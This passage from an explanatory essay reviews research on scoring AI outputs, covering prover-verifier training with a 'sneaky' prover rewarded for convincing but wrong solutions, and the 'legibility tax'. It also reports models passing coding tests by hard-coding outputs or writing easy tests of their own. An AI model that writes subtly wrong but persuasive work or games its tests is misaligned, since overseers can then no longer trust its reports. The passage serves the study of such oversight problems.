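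Over several rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool. The researchers attacked them with new provers, including one rewarded only for being convincing, right or wrong. A verifier about a hundredth of the prover's size (measured in computing power) withstood every attack after the first round, within the limits of the test. One about a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fifth round. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because the sneaky prover could easily predict its mistakes.

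The researchers also asked human contractors to judge solutions within 45 seconds. As the provers' training progressed, the contractors checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately, even though the training signal came only from the small verifier. They became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, but Kirchner and colleagues describe that part as a pilot study with possible design flaws. A developer would release only the helpful version, but the same procedure also produces a system that is good at writing subtle errors.

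The helpful prover solved many more problems than the model it was trained from, and its solutions were about as easy to check. But it solved fewer than a prover trained on correctness alone. The researchers call the accuracy lost by training for clarity a legibility tax. They suggest that a model might avoid this loss by working out the answer in one text and writing the explanation in another. The explanation would then be a separate report, which somebody would again have to score.

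The method also requires known answers. Without them, the developer can't tell which convincing solutions are wrong, and so has nothing to train the verifier on. Kirchner and colleagues hope that clarity learned on solved problems will carry over to unsolved ones, but they didn't test this. A planner could learn to set out its load calculations clearly and still leave out any mention of the gravel, because omitting a fact doesn't make a calculation harder to follow.

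### Replacing approval with checkable outcomes

When developers have the right answers, they can also leave the judge out and reward correctness directly. For example, they can reward a model when its program passes its tests, its final answer in mathematics matches the known one, or a proof checker accepts its proof. A commenter on Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* had suggested this kind of score for a theorem prover.

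The control experiment by Wen and colleagues supports this approach, and Kirchner and colleagues got their most accurate prover by rewarding correctness alone.

However, that prover's solutions became hard to read. It began to solve each problem in several different ways, and later in training its text was largely unintelligible even when the final answer was right. Contractors given 45 seconds became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions, especially on problems that the model often got wrong. The reward had favoured neither confusing people nor being clear to them. The control model in Wen and colleagues' reading task had a similar weakness. Poor readability may not matter when a machine has verified the answer, but it does when people use the same system for questions that no machine can verify and have to rely on its explanation.

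A test is still a proxy. In the coding task from Farquhar and colleagues, a program could pass by hard-coding the expected outputs, and a model that wrote its own tests learned to write easy ones. Developers can make these shortcuts harder by keeping some tests secret and writing them without the model's help. Proof checkers are stricter because a proof has to cover every case, but they can confirm only that the proof establishes the formal statement. A person still has to decide whether that statement expresses what they wanted to know.

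Plans and advice mostly lack such checks. Some outcomes arrive too late, like the flood that tests the pier, and others are never seen. The council builds one bridge and doesn't find out how the rejected designs would have done, and someone who follows advice not to apologise never learns what an apology would have achieved. Counterfactual oracles, which are rewarded only for answers that nobody reads, don't help because they also need a result that a machine can score. For many questions, people also disagree about what a good result would be, and no test can settle whether the town should have spent the money on a school or whether a quarrel was worth ending.

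Developers can combine the two kinds of score, using automatic tests for whatever a machine can check and human ratings for the rest. For the bridge, a program could check every beam and add up every cost, which would rule out many bad plans however well their reports read. But if a thousand designs pass, the program gives them all the same score, and the winner depends on the council's reaction to the one-page summaries.
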